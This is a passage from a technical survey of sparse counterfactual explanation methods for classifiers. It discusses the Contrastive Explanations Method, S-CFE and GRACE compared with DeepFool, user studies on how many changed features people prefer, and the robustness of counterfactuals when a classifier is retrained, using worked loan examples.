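Sparse searches can also include a penalty for changing features in the quantity they minimise. Wachter and colleagues do this with the L1 distance. The L1 penalty for changing a feature by δ is |δ|, which has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Ordinary gradient descent tends to jump back and forth across the corner without landing on it. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) observes that sparse solutions lie at these corners and calls stability a major concern. It replaces gradient descent with a mixed-integer program, which combines whole-number and continuous variables and can be handled by general-purpose solvers.

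The Contrastive Explanations Method keeps the gradients and handles the corner separately. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to explain a decision by what is absent as well as what is present. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu, so doctors call these symptoms pertinent negatives. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a kind of counterfactual, a small addition to the case that would change the label. The method also finds pertinent positives, the features that are enough on their own to produce the original label.

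To find a pertinent negative, the method minimises

c · h(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The function h is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin, so the search gains nothing by going further. The next two terms, the L1 length and the squared L2 length, form the elastic net, a penalty that statisticians use to select features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs cases. Its reconstruction error is again the measure of implausibility. Without this term and the restriction to additions, the method is an elastic-net attack. Dhurandhar and colleagues present their work as an example of turning attacks into explanations.

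Each iteration of the search first takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, which tends to change every feature. It then shrinks each change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to exactly zero. Finally, it moves any forbidden values back into the permitted range. The shrinking produces the sparsity, and the weight β controls how strong it is.

In the loan example, if the search has to end on the boundary and every feature can move in either direction, each feature changes by (μ|wⱼ| − β)/2, or not at all if that is negative. Here μ is the number that makes the total change in the score 0.6 points.

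| β | Income | Debt | Years employed | Late payments | L1 length | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.548 |
| 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.30 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.561 |
| 2 | +0.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.632 |
| 5 | +0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.750 |

When β is zero, the result is the same as DeepFool's. As β rises, features drop out, starting with the smallest weight, until only income is left. Dropping late payments adds little to the L2 length, while dropping debt adds much more. The elastic net can therefore find compromises that neither L1 nor L2 offers alone. However, the user can't set the number of features directly and has to try several values of β.

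The weight c also needs tuning. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) notes that objectives of this kind find no counterfactual until c is in the right range. It also shows that a sparse result can be hard to interpret, even with an autoencoder. In one example, a few changes to a handwritten 5 were enough for it to be classified as a 3, but it still looked like a 5. Adding a term that pulls the search towards a typical member of another class produced a recognisable 6, but changed more pixels.

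Restricting the search to additions suits handwriting, where adding means more ink on a blank background, but is awkward for loans. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating a feature's most typical value as "no signal", so that moving away from it counts as an addition. If most applicants have one late payment and the refused applicant has eight, having fewer would move her towards the typical value and so count as a removal. DeepFool allows removals, but a pertinent negative cannot include them.

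The researchers applied the method to tabular data from a large company's records of millions of invoices with different levels of fraud risk. They left out the autoencoder for this data because they judged every permitted combination of values to be reasonable, which would be true of few lending tables.

Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *S-CFE*, go further and penalise the number of changed features itself. Ideally, they would look for the case closest to the original under L2 that gets the desired decision, stays within the permitted ranges, resembles real cases with that decision, and changes at most m features. Since this problem is NP-hard, they turn most of the conditions into penalties and minimise

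‖x − x₀‖₂² + γL(x, y′) − τq(x, y′) + β‖x − x₀‖ₚ, with p from 0 up to but not including 1

The loss L measures how far the classifier is from giving the desired decision y′, and q estimates how common cases like x are among those with that decision. The last term counts the changed features when p is 0 and approximates that count for other values of p. S-CFE enforces the feature ranges directly rather than through a penalty.

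Each round takes a gradient step and then sets small changes to zero, as in the Contrastive Explanations Method, but it treats the larger changes differently. Suppose a gradient step produces DeepFool's change of (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and the threshold is 0.25. An L1 penalty removes the last two changes and shrinks the others by 0.25, leaving (0.15, −0.05, 0, 0). A penalty on the number of changed features also removes the last two but leaves the others at 0.4 and −0.3. This penalty doesn't depend on how far a feature moves, so it doesn't keep pulling useful changes back towards the original case as the L1 penalty does.

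However, because S-CFE penalizes the number of changed features, its search may settle on a set of features that is better than similar sets but not the best overall. With the L1 penalty and a linear score, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum like this. Neural networks and realistic estimates of q cause the same difficulty, so S-CFE adds to a problem that other methods already have.

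The search includes the term q because sparsity alone does not produce a realistic case. Sadiku and colleagues show this by turning a handwritten 9 into a 4. Penalising only the number of changed pixels gives a result that looks like an adversarial example, and using only the plausibility term also gives an unrealistic result. Combining the two gives a simple change that makes the 9 look like a 4. In an artificial example with two features, the search without q stops just past the boundary, as DeepFool would, far from the real cases on that side. Adding q moves the result in among those cases, which puts it farther from the original.

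Sadiku and colleagues report that on real datasets S-CFE produced sparser and more plausible counterfactuals than existing methods, while staying close to the original case and running efficiently. However, like the search of Wachter and colleagues, S-CFE can finish without changing the decision, and the user then has to increase γ and search again. Pal and colleagues point out this limitation, although they did not test S-CFE. SparseFool avoids the problem because it continues until the label changes.

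An analyst can limit the number of changed features by setting small changes to zero, or by choosing a few features with large gradients and taking the L2 step in those alone. DASH tries these restricted steps alongside full ones, and GRACE bases its search on them.

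## GRACE: restricting the DeepFool step to a few features

GRACE computes DeepFool's step but applies it to only a few features. Le, Wang and Lee (2020) designed GRACE to explain neural networks' predictions on tabular data to people with no training in machine learning. They accept that attacks can produce realistic cases with a different label, but argue that such cases are hard to understand as explanations "because all features are changed". Their tests use DeepFool as the baseline that "intervenes on all features", although they acknowledge that it was not designed to explain predictions.

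One example is a spam filter that uses 57 features of an email. The filter marks a message as spam, and GRACE explains this by changing one feature. If the average length of the longest capitalised words had been 1 instead of 158, the filter would have let the message through. Le and colleagues call the altered message a contrastive sample because it shows why the filter chose "spam" rather than "not spam".

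### Explanation by intervention

In causal research, an intervention means changing one input while holding the others constant and observing the result. Database researchers had adapted this idea to explain query results. Suppose a company's yearly sales total looks odd. The condition "orders from March" explains the total if removing only the rows that meet it changes the total.

Le and colleagues apply a similar test to a classifier. A statement about some of a case's features explains the label X if changing only those features to fit the statement changes the label to Y. Because the test changes only the classifier's input, it shows what the classifier responds to, not what causes the outcome in the world. For example, lowering a value in a patient's record may change the network's diagnosis without curing the patient.

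DeepFool's answers pass this test too, because the definition does not limit how many features may change. Le and colleagues therefore add an influence score. It is zero if the label stays the same, and otherwise

influence = 1 / (number of features changed)^λ

When λ = 0, the number of features doesn't affect the score. A positive λ gives shorter explanations higher scores, so with λ = 1, a one-feature explanation scores 1 and DeepFool's four-feature explanation for the refused loan applicant scores 0.25.

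GRACE looks for the closest case with a different label in which at most K features change, no two changed features carry nearly the same information, and every feature has a value it can take.

### The algorithm

Solving this problem exactly would be slow, so GRACE uses a greedy search:

1. Find the class with the nearest boundary, using DeepFool's distance estimate at the original case.
2. Rank the features by how strongly they affect the prediction.
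3. Go down the ranking and drop each feature that is too similar to one already kept.
4. Start with k = 1. Compute DeepFool's step from the gradients of all the features, but apply it only to the first k features on the list.
5. Move any value that is not allowed to an allowed one, for instance by rounding an age to a whole number.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the label changes or the number of steps reaches a limit.
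7. If the label has not changed, go back to the original case, raise k by one and try again, up to K.
8. Describe the changed features in a sentence.

Le and colleagues set K to 5 in their main tests. GRACE selects a target class once and keeps it, whereas DeepFool looks for the nearest class again at every step. In both methods, the user cannot choose the target class unless an analyst adapts the algorithm.

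Step 2 can rank the features in two ways. GRACE-Gradient uses the gradient of the new class's score at the original case. Le and colleagues worried that this gradient might not reflect the decision boundary near the case, so they also developed GRACE-Local, which trains a simple model, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree, on nearby training cases and ranks the features by their importance in that model. It uses only the four nearest cases that the network assigns to each class, or eight cases for two classes. Eight cases are too few to determine the importance of dozens of features, so the ranking may depend heavily on which cases are nearby.

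A minimum, a maximum and a data type define each feature's allowed values in step 5, and can come from the training data or from an expert. These limits apply to the whole dataset, so they do not stop GRACE from changing one applicant's age. An analyst can prevent that by deleting age from the ranked list.

### How far the restricted step goes

In the loan example, the refused applicant needs 0.6 points. The features, ranked by the size of their gradient, are income (0.8), debt (−0.6), years employed (0.4) and late payments (−0.2). With k = 1, GRACE keeps only the income part of DeepFool's step, a rise of 0.4 standard deviations, which adds just 0.32 points.

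The step falls short because DeepFool divides by the squared length of the whole gradient, as if all four features were going to move. Income contributes 0.64 of the squared length of 1.2, so each restricted step closes 53% of the remaining gap. The total increase in income is 0.4 after the first step, then 0.587, 0.674 and 0.714, approaching the 0.75 needed to reach the boundary by changing income alone.

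The table shows what happens if GRACE uses more features. The last two columns describe the point that the steps approach.

| Features used | Share of the gap closed per step | Changes in the limit | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 53% | +0.75 | 0.750 |
| Income, debt | 83% | +0.48, −0.36 | 0.600 |
| Income, debt, years employed | 97% | +0.414, −0.310, +0.207 | 0.557 |
| All four | 100% | +0.4, −0.3, +0.2, −0.1 | 0.548 |

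For each set of features, this limit is the shortest L2 change that uses only those features. Adding debt accounts for most of the reduction in length. GRACE would not detect this because it stops at the first k that changes the label, without checking whether one more feature would make the total change much smaller.

Limits on the features can force GRACE to change more than one. If income can rise by at most 0.5, the one-feature search gets stuck at the cap, as the L1 version of DeepFool does. GRACE then starts again with income and debt, and approaches the changes in the second row of the table, which stay under the cap. SparseFool would instead raise income to the cap before changing debt.

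On wide tables the steps can become very small. If 57 features had equal gradients, changing one of them would close less than 2% of the gap per step, and halving the gap would take about 39 steps. The search might then reach its step limit and add a second feature even though the first would have been enough.

For a linear score, the restricted steps also get closer to the boundary without ever crossing it, and GRACE's published algorithm has no overshoot to correct this. Dividing by the squared gradients of only the selected features would fix the slow progress. In the loan example, this gives a single step of 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.64 = 0.75, and DeepFool's usual 2% overshoot would then get the loan approved.

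### The printed formula

The calculation above compares the scores of both classes at the current point, as DeepFool does. The formula that Le and colleagues printed is slightly different:

r = |f_v(x̃) − f_C(x)| (∇f_v(x̃) − ∇f_C(x)) / ‖∇f_v(x̃) − ∇f_C(x)‖²

Here C is the original class, v is the new one, x̃ is the current point and x is the original case. The algorithm computes the new class's score at the current point, but keeps the original class's score, f_C(x), and its gradient at their starting values. It therefore ignores any fall in the original class's score and overestimates the remaining gap.

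Suppose the lender's network outputs −0.3 for "approve" and 0.3 for "refuse", and a change in the case moves the two outputs by equal amounts in opposite directions. The table compares the two formulas when only income can change.

| Step | Income change, both scores current | Gap in score left | Income change, printed formula | Gap in score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.400 | 0.280 | +0.400 | 0.280 |
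| 2 | +0.587 | 0.131 | +0.693 | 0.045 |
| 3 | +0.674 | 0.061 | +0.908 | none: approved |

The printed formula crosses the boundary, but it raises income by £9,084 when £7,500 would be enough. Searching back along the line would remove the excess.

The difference may be a misprint. The printed algorithm also refers to a nonexistent point before the starting point. The README for the code released by Le and colleagues contains commands and sample output but no formula, so anyone reproducing the results would need to check the source code to see which version it uses.

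### Dropping redundant features

Two features can be so closely related that mentioning both in an explanation adds little. Le and colleagues give the example of a message that would have been classified as spam if it had contained more "!" and "!!!". They would prefer to pair "!" with an unrelated word.

To detect such pairs, GRACE uses symmetrical uncertainty, which compares two columns across the whole dataset:

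SU(i, j) = 2 × IG(i | j) / (H(i) + H(j))

H is the entropy of a column, which measures how unpredictable its values are. IG, the information gain, is how much knowing column j reduces the entropy of column i. Symmetrical uncertainty is 0 if the columns are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. GRACE first groups continuous values into intervals, because the formula needs categories. It then drops a feature if its symmetrical uncertainty with a higher-ranked one exceeds a limit γ, which Le and colleagues set at 0.5.

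With this limit, GRACE removes only features that closely duplicate another. For example, two yes-or-no columns that are each "yes" in half of the rows have an entropy of 1 bit each. If they agree in 90% of rows, their information gain and symmetrical uncertainty are both 0.53, and GRACE drops one column. If they agree in 80% of rows, both measures are 0.28, and GRACE keeps both columns.

Avoiding redundancy may make the changed case less plausible. If a table records both income and income tax, GRACE would probably choose only one of them to change. Its contrastive sample could then be an applicant who earns £7,500 more and pays the same tax. The explanation is shorter, but the stronger the relation between the two columns, the less likely such an applicant is to exist.

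### From numbers to a sentence

GRACE puts the differences into a template such as "had ..., it would have been classified as X rather than Y". The wording can give the exact difference, a rough comparison such as "twice as frequent", or a direction such as "higher". Le and colleagues leave the choice to the user because the best level of detail depends on the feature and the audience.

The wording of a GRACE explanation can go beyond what the search found. In one example, GRACE reduces the frequency of "credit" in a spam message from 0.470 to 0.225 and that of "money" from 0.470 to 0.190. The explanation is that the message uses both words twice as often as a legitimate ("ham") message. The lower frequencies come from a single computed message, so they do not show how often legitimate messages use either word.

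Another example uses breast-cancer data in which each feature is a grade from 1 to 10. GRACE raises the grade for "bare nuclei" from 1 to 10 and produces the sentence "if there were 9 more bare nucleus, the patient would be classified as malignant". The template wrongly presents the grade as a count. The explanation is also short, but it describes the largest change this feature allows. The README's sample explanation describes an increase in "char_freq_%24", a column name that a lay reader would not recognize as the frequency of dollar signs.

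### Tests on eleven datasets

Le and colleagues tested GRACE on eleven public datasets with 5 to 216 features and 476 to 19,020 rows. They trained a neural network on 80% of each dataset, used 10% to tune it, and generated contrastive samples for the remaining 10%. They averaged the results over ten runs.

Besides DeepFool, the baselines included NearestCT, which returns the nearest training case with a different label. Such a case is real and therefore plausible, but it usually differs from the original in many features. On the spam data, it differed from the original message in an average of 17.5 of the 57 features, and on the musk data, which describes molecules, in 148 of 166.

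DeepFool changed every feature in every dataset. On average across the datasets, GRACE-Gradient changed 2.3 features and GRACE-Local changed 2.5. The table also gives their information scores, which Le and colleagues calculate from how redundant the changed features are and how often the label changed.

| Dataset | Features, all changed by DeepFool | Changed by GRACE-Gradient | Changed by GRACE-Local | Information: DeepFool | GRACE-Gradient | GRACE-Local |
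|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| diabetes | 8 | 1.96 | 1.55 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| cancer95 | 9 | 2.66 | 2.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| magic | 10 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| eegeye | 14 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| segment | 19 | 3.84 | 2.42 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| cancer92 | 30 | 4.50 | 3.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| biodeg | 41 | 1.93 | 3.07 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
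| spam | 57 | 1.09 | 2.95 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| musk | 166 | 2.85 | 3.74 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| mfeat | 216 | 2.76 | 3.28 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

GRACE reduces the number of changed features most on wide tables. On mfeat, which describes handwritten digits, GRACE-Gradient changed fewer than 3 of 216 features. The gradient ranking needed far fewer features than the local ranking on the spam data, but more on segment, which describes regions of images.

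Limiting the number of features lowers fidelity. With K = 5, both versions had a fidelity of about 0.8, so roughly one search in five failed to change the label and produced no explanation. Fidelity rose to about 0.95 when Le and colleagues allowed 12.5% of the features. On mfeat, that would be 27 features, far too many to list in a sentence. In the README's sample run on the spam data, Le and colleagues report that every search succeeded, with an average of 1.254 features changed.

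### What the scores reward

Le and colleagues compute the information score by subtracting the average symmetrical uncertainty between the changed features from 1, then multiplying the result by fidelity so that a method gets no credit for samples that keep their old label. DeepFool outscored both versions of GRACE on eegeye, cancer95 and mfeat, and one of the two on segment, biodeg and spam. A large set of changed features can therefore be less redundant on average than a small one, even after GRACE has removed the strongest duplicates.

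GRACE's high scores elsewhere come partly from its short explanations, because an explanation with only one feature has no redundancy. On eegeye, a dataset of brain activity recordings, GRACE-Gradient changed one feature per case and scored 0.64. With no redundancy to subtract, that score must equal its fidelity, so the search apparently failed in more than a third of cases.

Le and colleagues tested the redundancy filter separately on two datasets. Lowering γ from 1 (filter off) to 0.5 raised the information score before the adjustment for fidelity. On musk, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 with the gradient ranking and from 0.36 to 0.54 with the local ranking. On segment, it rose by only 0.02 and 0.05, respectively.

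For the overall comparison they expanded the influence score:

influence = fidelity × information × domain / average number of features changed

Here information is the score before the adjustment for fidelity, and domain is the share of samples whose values are all allowed. Dividing by the number of features changed guarantees DeepFool a low score. On the spam data, a perfect result that changed all 57 features would score 1/57, or about 0.018. DeepFool scored 0.01 and GRACE-Gradient 0.88. On mfeat, DeepFool could have scored at most 0.005. These scores reflect the difference in the number of features changed and are not separate evidence that GRACE's explanations are better.

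DeepFool's domain score averaged about 0.86, while GRACE always produced allowed values. Pal and colleagues found only 10.8% of DeepFool's results valid, but their rules also covered fixed features, one-way changes and categories. The domain score also seems to have been more lenient about whole numbers. DeepFool's influence of 0.07 on cancer95 is possible only if nearly all of its samples counted as allowed, even though that dataset's columns contain whole numbers and DeepFool produces fractions. None of the eleven datasets concerns lending, where fixed features and one-way changes matter most.

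None of these measures includes how far the features moved, although GRACE's stated aim is to find the closest case that meets its conditions. Changing fewer features usually means changing each of them more, as in the loan example, but the tests don't measure how much more.

The choice of competitors also limits the conclusions. Le and colleagues used the L2 version of DeepFool, which changes every feature by design, and did not test the L1 version or SparseFool. They object, reasonably, that the L1 search of Wachter and colleagues may select redundant features, but they did not compare GRACE with it. Their results show that GRACE's changes are much sparser than those of a method with no preference for sparsity, but not whether GRACE is better than other sparse methods.

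### The user studies

Le and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to test whether people understood the explanations. They compared GRACE with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one case and lists the most important features. Both methods explained why a network had classified one patient's breast-cancer sample as malignant.

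GRACE's explanation named two features. According to it, the patient would have had a benign diagnosis if the bare nuclei grade had been 7 points lower and the clump thickness grade 9 points lower. LIME's explanation covered five features and included the statement that a bare nuclei grade of 6 or lower would make the prediction 0.15 less malignant on average. LIME normally shows a chart, so Le and colleagues put its explanation into sentences themselves.

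Each participant rated either a GRACE or a LIME explanation from 1 to 10. GRACE averaged 6.35 for being intuitive and friendly, compared with 4.76 for LIME, and 7.35 for being comprehensible, compared with 5.52. Both differences were statistically significant. Judging by the degrees of freedom, there were about 44 participants. The explanations differed in several ways, including the number of features, the wording and the kind of explanation. GRACE also did better in a further experiment where both methods came with a chart of five features and a text about two, so the number of features in the text does not explain the whole difference.

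A second study tested whether people could use the explanations. About 39 participants, all with a US graduate degree, had to adjust the patient's values to change the network's diagnosis. When Le and colleagues ran the answers through the network, the diagnosis changed 75% of the time for participants who had seen GRACE's explanation, compared with 16% for LIME. The paper's summary describes this as up to 60% more accurate, which refers to the difference of 59 percentage points.

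The task suited GRACE because its explanation described a change that would reverse the diagnosis. Participants who saw it could succeed by copying that change, while those who saw LIME's list had to work out how far to move each feature. The study shows that people can follow a counterfactual when they need one, but not that GRACE helped them understand the network better.

Le and colleagues did not show participants an explanation from DeepFool. A DeepFool explanation would also have contained a complete answer to the second task, but participants would have had to copy nine values, most of them fractions, instead of two. The studies therefore don't show how many people would have managed that, or whether they would have found the longer list harder to understand.

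## Whether fewer changed features make a better explanation

The main criticism of DeepFool rests on the assumption that an explanation is better when it changes fewer features. Few researchers have tested this on people, and the results are mixed. People seem more willing to act on a very short list of changes, but they don't find it more convincing. In a loan decision, a short list can also describe an applicant who is unlikely to exist, and it doesn't ensure that the same changes will lead to approval if the bank retrains its classifier.

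### The case for short explanations

An applicant has to remember an explanation and act on it, and each extra feature makes both harder. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) argues that a person may not be able to change every feature, or even keep track of them all. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) adds that sparsity concentrates a person's effort on a few features. New methods still aim for sparsity. *FCx* (2026), for example, tries to minimise the number of changed features to make the explanation easier to interpret.

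As *NICE* points out, the claim that people prefer sparse explanations comes from psychology. Psychologists have found that people like explanations that cite fewer causes, but one cause can change several columns in a table. Getting a better-paid job, for example, may raise an applicant's income and savings and reset her years of employment to zero.

In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Keane, Kenny and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods and concluded that the case for sparsity rested on intuition, sometimes with a vague reference to the limits of memory. Most researchers didn't say how many changes were too many. The limits given by those who did ranged from one or two changes to between 8 and 30. Only 21% of the methods had had any user testing, and only 7% had been tested against another method.

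### What user studies found

According to Keane and colleagues, a group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests of sparsity. Participants rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with a single change. Earlier studies had shown that counterfactuals can help people, but they could not reveal this preference because they used only single changes.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested a much wider range, with counterfactuals that changed between 1 and 14 features. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine applying for one. Each participant submitted 16 facts, such as job position, working hours and best score in an English test. Everyone then received a rejection and five counterfactuals, which the researchers chose from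 a pool of 4,057 profiles. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable each counterfactual was as an explanation for the rejection and how willing they would be to make the changes.

The number of changed features had no detectable effect on whether people found the explanation reasonable. Willingness to act was highest when the fewest features changed, fell as the number grew, and then levelled off. Participants' comments help explain the difference. One participant, whose counterfactual only raised teleworking from under two hours a day to between two and four, wrote "Almost same" and gave it the lowest rating as an explanation. Another gave the highest rating to a list of ten changes, including a rise from employee to company president. People called single changes easy to make, but objected that eleven or twelve would take too much time and money.

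The participants who doubted the short explanations were right. The imaginary bank rejected everyone because the loan was too large for their income, which the researchers had left out of the profiles, so more teleworking would not have secured the loan. A true explanation that changed only one feature might have been more convincing, so the result on reasonableness is weaker evidence against sparsity than it seems. This flaw affects the result on willingness to act less.

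In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 online workers 20 different cases of a refused loan and asked them to choose between two ways of reversing each refusal. The workers chose the option with fewer changes about 69% of the time and the closer option about 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They also disagreed about which changes were hard; one, for example, would rather move from a private to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

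In a second study, with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues built a model of these individual differences. In the model, people first rule out any option that changes a feature by more than they find acceptable. They then pick the option with the smallest total change, weighted by how hard they find each feature to change. The model predicted 84% of choices without using the number of changed features.

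In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues collected ratings of 85 counterfactuals from 167 people. The counterfactuals came from three datasets, on poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. About 24 people rated each counterfactual for qualities such as understandability and satisfaction. Across all 85, the correlation between the number of changed features and the average rating was below 0.1 in absolute value. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. They found no clear pattern for heart disease.

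The direction of these preferences is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, their negative correlation for mushrooms would mean that people preferred more changes. The study also had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, too few to reliably detect correlations weaker than about 0.5.

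*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which people wrote their own counterfactuals. These lay well away from the decision boundary and resembled typical members of the other class, so people don't seem to look for the nearest boundary crossing. This counts against DeepFool's output, however many features it changes, because DeepFool stops just past the boundary.

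Neither these studies nor GRACE's tested a typical DeepFool explanation, in which every feature changes slightly. In the car-loan study, the long lists contained large changes, such as earning a doctorate. People might react differently to twenty small changes, or to the same list with the four largest at the top.

### When features move together

Changing only one of two related features, such as income and income tax, can produce an unrealistic case. Suppose a lender adds 0.6 points for each standard deviation of income and the same for savings. The two have a correlation of 0.9, so applicants with high incomes nearly always have high savings. An applicant with average values of both is 0.9 points short of the approval boundary. She could reach it by raising her income alone by 1.5 standard deviations or by raising both features by 0.75, which is the change DeepFool finds.

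This comparison of the two answers assumes that income and savings follow a joint normal distribution. The table shows the share of applicants who are at least as unusual as each changed case. The last two rows replace savings with debt, which also has a correlation of 0.9 with income but lowers the score by 0.6 points per standard deviation.

| Second feature | Change | Applicants at least as unusual |
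|---|---|---|
| Savings | income +1.5 | 0.3% |
| Savings | income +0.75, savings +0.75 | 74% |
| Debt | income +1.5 | 0.3% |
| Debt | income +0.75, debt −0.75 | 0.4% |

Changing both income and savings gives a far more typical applicant than changing only one of them. Changing both income and debt hardly helps, because people with higher incomes usually owe more, while DeepFool's applicant has a higher income and owes less. DeepFool uses only the classifier's weights and has no information about how features are correlated, so changing more features gives a realistic applicant only when the weights happen to match the correlations.

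The sparse answer can also exaggerate what the applicant has to do. Suppose each additional standard deviation of income leads her to save 0.9 standard deviations more. Both features then contribute to her score, so a raise of 0.79 standard deviations is enough, about half of the 1.5 in the one-feature explanation. The advice can still be just to earn more, even though the resulting case differs in two features. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* points out that useful advice has to take such causal relations into account. A correlation between income and savings is not enough, because it doesn't show whether a raise would increase her savings.

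In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) compared three methods on a borrower from the Give Me Some Credit data whom the classifier had rejected. Growing Spheres searches for the nearest case under L2, as DeepFool does, but without gradients. Actionable Recourse uses integer programming to find an easy change that would reverse a linear classifier's decision. C-CHVAE searches among cases that are realistic according to a generative network.

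| Feature | Original | Growing Spheres | Actionable Recourse | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments over 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of credit limit used | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Debt ratio | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
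| Credit lines | 3 | 3.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Property loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Features changed | | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Actionable Recourse gives the shortest explanation, but its changes include paying two more bills 60 to 89 days late. Growing Spheres changes every feature slightly and produces a negative number of property loans. C-CHVAE produces a believable borrower who pays on time but is much farther from the original. The original borrower can't undo seven late payments, so even this explanation only helps with future behaviour.

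Explanations that change the same number of features can also differ greatly in difficulty. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2020) describes a hypothetical 22-year-old without a degree whose loan application fails. One explanation tells her to cut her card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raise her savings from $200 to $600. Another tells her to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and reduce her other loans from five to two. Both change two features, but the first requires her to move a total of 40 percentile points in the ranking of all applicants, and the second 75.

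*Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) measures the conflict between sparsity and plausibility on the Adult data, using a logistic regression. Growing Spheres changed 14 features each time, while DiCE, a method that generates several different counterfactuals, changed 2.2 on average. Under a statistical model of the data, the median log-likelihood, which is higher for more typical cases, was 345 for Growing Spheres and −24,752 for DiCE. The sparser counterfactuals were much less typical, but sparsity may not explain the whole gap because the two methods also differ in other ways.

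One response to this conflict is to offer several counterfactuals. In *countARFactuals*, Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) score each candidate on validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity, and return every valid candidate that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on another. An applicant could then compare a large change in income with smaller changes in income and savings. Their method can also keep most features fixed and draw realistic values for the rest. But in the savings example, only about 3 in 10,000 applicants with average savings earn enough for approval, so a search that keeps savings fixed has almost no realistic cases to choose from.

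### When the bank retrains its classifier

Advice based on a point just past the boundary can fail after a small change to the classifier, however few features the point changes. In the earlier loan example with four features, DeepFool's counterfactual scores 0.012 after the 2% overshoot, and so does the one-feature counterfactual, which raises income by 0.765 standard deviations. If the bank retrains its classifier and the new version scores everyone 0.02 points lower, both scores fall below zero and the bank refuses the loan in either case.

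The sparse answer can even be more fragile, because it depends entirely on one weight. Suppose retraining lowers the weight of income from 0.8 to 0.78 and leaves the applicant's original score at −0.6. DeepFool's answer then scores 0.004 and is still approved, but the one-feature answer scores −0.003 and is rejected. The one-feature answer also fails under the original classifier if the applicant's debt rises by 0.03 standard deviations while she works towards the raise.

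Even without new data, a bank could have chosen a different classifier, since many prediction problems have several models that are about equally accurate but give different predictions for the same person. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) attributes the term for this, "predictive multiplicity", to Marx and colleagues. An applicant's explanation then depends partly on which of these models the bank happened to pick.

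Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci tested how well counterfactuals survive such a switch. Using the Give Me Some Credit and HELOC datasets, they generated counterfactuals for one model and checked them on others with similar error rates, including linear models and random forests (collections of decision trees). Counterfactuals from C-CHVAE kept the desired decision more often than those from Growing Spheres and Actionable Recourse in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes. The researchers call the other two methods "sparse", meaning that their changes are small under a norm such as L1 or L2, so the test doesn't show what happens when a method changes fewer features.

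These results suggest that a larger change is safer. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, accept this for linear classifiers, which have a single flat boundary, but not for neural networks. Suppose a network approves applicants only if one feature lies between 2 and 3, and the applicant starts at 0. Moving to 2.9 is a larger change than moving to 2.1, but both points are 0.1 from a boundary. Black and colleagues prove that even in a network with one hidden layer, moving a counterfactual farther from the original case can bring it closer to a second boundary.

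Black and colleagues recommend looking for points where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change within a region. They show that if engineers retrain only the last layer, a small Lipschitz constant and high confidence limit how much the gradients around a point can change. Since gradients indicate the direction of nearby boundaries, those boundaries should then shift less. The proof doesn't establish how many counterfactuals will remain valid after retraining, so Black and colleagues also tested the idea experimentally.

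Their remedy, Stable Neighbor Search (SNS), takes a counterfactual from any other method and looks within a fixed distance of it for the point x′ that maximises

∫₀¹ σ(t x′) dt

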